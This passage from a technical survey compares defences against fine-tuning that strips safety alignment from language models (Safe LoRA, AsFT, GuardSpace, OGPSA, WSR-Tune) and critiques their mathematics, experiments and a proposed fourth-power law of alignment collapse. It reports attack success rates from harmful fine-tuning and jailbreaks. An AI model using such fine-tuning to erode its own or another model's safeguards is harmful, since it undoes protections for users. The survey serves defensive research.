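Suppose alignment changed a layer's output only along (1, 1). The projection then replaces both numbers in an output with their average. With a threshold of 0.35, two updates would fare as follows:

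| Output of the update | Projection onto (1, 1) | Cosine similarity | Output after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.89 | (3, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The method needs no data and no further training, only the two sets of released weights. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had an attack success rate of 3.0% before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Quality, LoRA | Quality, Safe LoRA |
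|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.5 of 10 | 6.3 of 10 |
| Dialogue summaries and some harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.1 of 10 | 5.6 of 10 |

The summarising task is the most informative. The model scored 34% on it before training. Measured from that baseline, Safe LoRA kept about 95% of the improvement while removing most of the damage to safety, and it projected only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices to do so. Llama 3 8B needed projections in about 35% of its adapted matrices.

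Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples alone, then used Safe LoRA to project every update. The model's safety and quality returned almost exactly to their original values. Deleting the updates would have had the same result, and Safe LoRA appears, from its mathematics, to come close to deleting them.

The exact projection formula does not work for the adapted matrices in Llama 2 7B because they are square. If $V$ has full rank, its output directions cover the whole space, so $C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. If $V$ has lower rank, the inverse in the formula does not exist. The main experiments use a faster substitute, $VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, which is not a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of $V$ by that direction's squared strength divided by $\|V\|_F$. For a square matrix, the average of these factors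 equals the root-mean-square size of an entry in $V$. Alignment usually changes weights by far less than 0.01, so the substitute shrinks most of the update almost to nothing.

Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by choosing a few matrices and cancelling their updates. Deleting the updates in the same 7 matrices would show whether the alignment directions contribute anything beyond the choice of matrices.

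### The "narrow safety basin"

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar restriction during training. Their method adds a penalty to the loss for the part of the update outside the alignment directions:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-C)\,\Delta W\|^2$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the update (2, −1) in the example above has (1.5, −1.5) left over after the projection, so its penalty is 4.5. The update (3, 1) has (1, −1) left over, so its penalty is 2.

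The method builds on a 2024 finding by Peng and colleagues that an aligned model stays safe under moderate random changes to its weights but abruptly becomes unsafe when the changes get larger. They called the safe region a safety basin. Yang and colleagues found that the basin is long in the alignment direction and narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. They conclude that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is the main danger.

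Being nearly at right angles to the alignment direction does not show that an update is harmful, because almost every direction in a space with millions of dimensions meets that condition. This includes the random directions in which Peng and colleagues' models tolerated moderate changes. Yang and colleagues report, as evidence that harmful updates are special, that their average cosine similarity with the alignment direction is 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. But a random direction in a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix should have a similarity of only about 0.0002, so their random baseline is higher than chance would produce.

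The penalty therefore applies to almost any update, harmful or not. AsFT also uses Safe LoRA's formula for $C$, so it has the same problem with square matrices. If AsFT used Safe LoRA's faster substitute instead, $C\,\Delta W$ would be tiny and the penalty would be close to an ordinary penalty on the size of the update.

AsFT did well in its developers' tests, and like Safe LoRA it needs only the base and aligned weights. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to classify news, with harmful examples making up 0% to 20% of the data. On average, 21.5% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8% respectively. A plain penalty on the size of the update would be the natural control.

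### Leaving harmful inputs unaffected

Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict what an update writes to a layer's output, but not which inputs trigger it. But in Jain, Lubana and colleagues' experiments, safety updates differed from other updates most clearly in the inputs that triggered them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restrict the input side instead. Their method, GuardSpace, runs several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects the activations $X$ that enter each weight matrix. It then finds the directions that these activations do not use and builds a projection $P$ onto them. Because $PX=0$, a LoRA update $BA$ multiplied by $P$ has no effect on those activations:

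$$(W'+BAP)X=W'X$$

Here $W'$ is the frozen part of the matrix. Suppose harmful activations all lie along (1, 1), and fine-tuning would change the weights of one output by (2, 0), which would raise that output by 2 for the harmful activation (1, 1). The projection turns the change into (1, −1), which adds nothing to the output for (1, 1) but still adds 2 for the ordinary activation (1, −1).

This also avoids the problem of frozen layers receiving changed inputs. The first adapted layer gives the same output as before for the collected prompts, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the network.

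The guarantee holds only for the collected prompts, and only if their activations leave some directions completely unused. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than an activation has dimensions, and the projection then has to rely on directions that harmful activations use only weakly. Protection against other harmful requests depends on their activations resembling the collected ones. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe. With 220 or more, the rate fell to between 4% and 6%.

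GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of each matrix that contribute least to its outputs on harmful prompts, and freezes the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately on Llama 2 7B Chat, using school maths data with 10% harmful examples:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
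| Input projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |

The projection provides nearly all the protection. When the harmful share of the training data rose to 20%, GuardSpace kept unsafe answers at 2.4%, compared with 20.8% for AsFT and 60.0% for ordinary LoRA. These results are good evidence for restricting the input side of updates, although Zhang and colleagues did not test training on harmful examples alone.

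*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* proposes WSR-Tune, which expresses the weights in new coordinates and freezes some of them. This is less strict than blocking all updates along harmful input directions, because training can still change the unfrozen entries along those directions.

### Protecting general ability while training safety

Projection can also work the other way round. Safety training often costs a model some general ability, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to prevent this with a method called OGPSA. It calculates gradients on small sets of ordinary examples, one set for each ability to preserve. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span these gradients, each step of safety training uses

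$$\tilde g=g-UU^\top g$$

where $g$ is the safety gradient. If the reference gradient lies along (1, 1) and the safety gradient is (2, −1), the method discards (0.5, 0.5) and trains with (1.5, −1.5). Safe LoRA would have kept exactly the part that this method throws away. For a very small step, the remaining part leaves the loss on the reference examples unchanged. Sun and colleagues stress that this holds only locally and does not guarantee that the model keeps every ability.

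In the reported results, OGPSA raised the average gain over ten benchmarks from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT followed by DPO. But the average gain is an average of relative changes, so a benchmark with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Llama scored 1.9% before safety training, 0.3% after ordinary safety training and 3.3% with OGPSA. The three-point difference between the last two scores accounts for more than the entire difference in Llama's average gain.

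The individual scores, which allow a fairer comparison, show that Llama kept more ability with OGPSA than with ordinary safety training but gained somewhat less safety. Its instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 57.7 with OGPSA and to 43.3 with ordinary safety training. Its scores on two safety tests were 94.5 and 45.8 with OGPSA, compared with 99.9 and 59.4 with ordinary safety training.

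The protected directions also go out of date as the weights change. In a DPO experiment on Qwen, recalculating them every five steps gave scores of 3.35% on SimpleQA and 72.6 on a safety test. Calculating them only once gave 1.5% and 65.1, close to the scores from ordinary DPO.

The methods differ in what they restrict and what they need besides the fine-tuning data:

| Method | What it restricts | What else it needs |
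|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Outputs of the update, after training | Base and aligned weights |
| AsFT | Outputs of the update, during training | Base and aligned weights |
| GuardSpace | Inputs that trigger the update | A few hundred harmful prompts |
| WSR-Tune | Selected entries along harmful input directions | Harmful requests with refusals |
| OGPSA | Safety gradients that affect general ability | 100–200 ordinary examples per ability |

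### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why training that starts in an apparently safe direction can become unsafe. In a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should start almost at right angles to the few directions that matter for safety. But they argue that the curvature of the task's loss then bends training towards those directions.

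A model with two weights shows how. Let $x$ matter only for the new task and let $s$ matter for safety, with both starting at zero. The task loss is $-x-xs$, and the loss of safety is $s^2/2$. At the start, changing $s$ does nothing for the task, so gradient descent moves only $x$. But once $x$ is positive, the term $-xs$ means that raising $s$ also helps. Early in training, $x$ is about equal to the training time $t$, and $s$ is about $t^2/2$:

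| Training time | $x$ | $s$ | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |

Doubling the training time quadruples $s$. Since the loss of safety depends on the square of $s$, it becomes sixteen times larger.

For a general model, let $g$ be the task gradient at the start and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes its curvature. The change in the weights after a short time $t$ is

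$$\Delta\theta=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+\dots$$

The theory applies under three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few directions, in which small changes strongly affect the model's answers. The gradient $g$ must have almost no component along them. The curvature term $Hg$ must have a substantial component along them, of strength $\gamma$. The gradient term then does almost no harm, but the curvature term moves the weights in the sensitive directions in proportion to $t^2$, and the loss of safety grows as about $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

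The derivation also assumes that the starting model is exactly optimal for safety, though a weaker condition is enough. It further assumes that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, which AdamW does not do. The law applies only during an early window of training. Before that window, any small component of $g$ along the sensitive directions dominates, and after it the approximation is no longer accurate.

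The proof also has a gap, because its formula for the loss of safety is an approximation whose error can be as large as some multiple of $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so subtracting the error can make the lower limit negative. The fourth-power law does hold in the two-weight example, which has no such error. The law is plausible in general, but the published argument does not establish it.

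Springer and colleagues conclude that defences based on projection give only temporary protection, which applies to a defence that checks the direction of the update only at the start. But if a method removes every component of the update along fixed directions at every step, curvature cannot push the weights back along those directions. It can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training, as the reference directions in OGPSA did. GuardSpace fixes its projection before training and still worked well, so any such change mattered little in its tests.

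### How well experiments fit the theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models. To check whether safety depends on few directions, they calculated gradients on 100 safe answers and measured how strongly small weight changes would affect those answers. Most of the effect was concentrated in a few directions. However, 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions, and they had compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, so the result had to look low-dimensional to some extent.

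They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and measured how far each update lay along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was low for ordinary data and high for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice. The measure missed a set of ordinary instructions chosen because they damage safety, although training on them raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. With LoRA, overlap did not clearly predict harmfulness. The measure also grows with the size of the update, so it may partly reflect how much each dataset changed the weights.

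None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law. That would require measuring safety repeatedly during training and estimating $\gamma$, which the researchers consider too resource-intensive. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school maths left the Llama model's harmfulness at 1.10, so the results don't suggest that damage is inevitable.

### Drift towards harmful directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked safety during training in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained a model separately on harmful answers and on safety preferences to get reference directions for changes in its weights. Moving the weights along the harmful directions made the model steadily less safe, while the safety direction made it safer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction.

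The weights drifted steadily in the harmful directions and hardly moved in the safety direction. In the first phase, the drift reached about 6 units while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. In the second phase, the drift slowed but the score fell below 1. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and datasets.

The late collapse fits a safety basin and the general shape of the fourth-power law. The drift fits the theory less well, because Springer and colleagues predict that it starts slowly and speeds up, but Wang and colleagues observed it slowing down after a fast start. The harmful directions in one study are not the sensitive directions in the other, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

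It is also unclear whether the drift is specifically towards harm. Wang and colleagues used SFT for both the harmful directions and the ordinary fine-tuning, but DPO for the safety direction. Any two rounds of SFT may move a model partly in the same direction, as Ponkshe and colleagues' maths and harmful updates did. The shared movement could, for example, be towards answering every request. Measuring the drift along a direction from a second harmless dataset would show how much of it is common to all SFT.

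The researchers also use these directions to score individual training examples. They calculate the update that each example would cause, scale it to a standard length in each matrix, and subtract its component along the safety direction from its component along the harmful one. A high score marks an example that pushes the model towards harmful behaviour, even if its text looks harmless.

### Safer, or only less trained?

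A defence that stops a model from learning will also stop it from becoming unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore compared LoRA and Safe LoRA on tasks with answers that they could check. They trained four models with several settings and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. The table gives accuracy first and the share of harmful answers second, using the most accurate version for each method:

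| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, school maths | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% |
| Llama 8B, school maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen 8B, school maths | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Llama 1B, science | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
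| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

On school maths, Safe LoRA made all three models safer with little or no loss of accuracy. On science, it made the two larger models less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA did. The results also depend on the version of Safe LoRA. After maths training, the safest version of Llama 8B gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of the requests, but its maths accuracy was 49.7%, so it kept only a sixth of the improvement from ordinary LoRA.

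Poor ability can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge often labelled these answers harmful. It labelled 48.7% of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers harmful after LoRA and 5.8% after Safe LoRA, but some of that drop came from Safe LoRA keeping the answers more coherent. Results also varied by benchmark. After maths training, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

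Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety usually fell in the first one or two passes through the data and then partly recovered. Longer training therefore does not always do more damage to safety, although the drift experiments might suggest that it does.

The tests of WSR-Tune include several rival methods, among them SafeDelta, which edits the weights after fine-tuning to restore safety. These are the attack success rates, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy on school maths:

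| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% / 41.2% | 10.0% / 45.9% | 5.4% / 69.8% | 3.6% / 67.3% |
| AsFT | 5.3% / 19.7% | 0.9% / 28.4% | 4.8% / 36.6% | 3.7% / 71.6% |
| SafeDelta | 5.6% / 19.8% | 1.0% / 28.4% | 4.5% / 64.4% | 3.8% / 66.9% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% / 39.0% | 1.4% / 49.6% | 5.0% / 70.8% | 2.7% / 70.8% |

AsFT had the lowest attack success rate on both Llama models, but it roughly halved the smaller one's maths accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. AsFT and SafeDelta work in different ways but reached almost the same accuracy on each Llama model, which suggests that both changed the models little. AsFT would be expected to do so if its penalty mostly limits the size of the update.

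Earlier comparisons could easily have missed this. In GuardSpace's tests, ordinary LoRA raised Llama 2's maths accuracy only from 13.8% to 23.8%, so a method that limited learning would not have scored much lower.

WSR-Tune kept most or all of the improvement on the task. However, simply mixing safety examples into the training data gave similar results on Llama 3.1 8B trained on harder maths problems. Mixing gave 6.2% attack success and 14.0% accuracy, compared with 5.6% and 13.7% for WSR-Tune.
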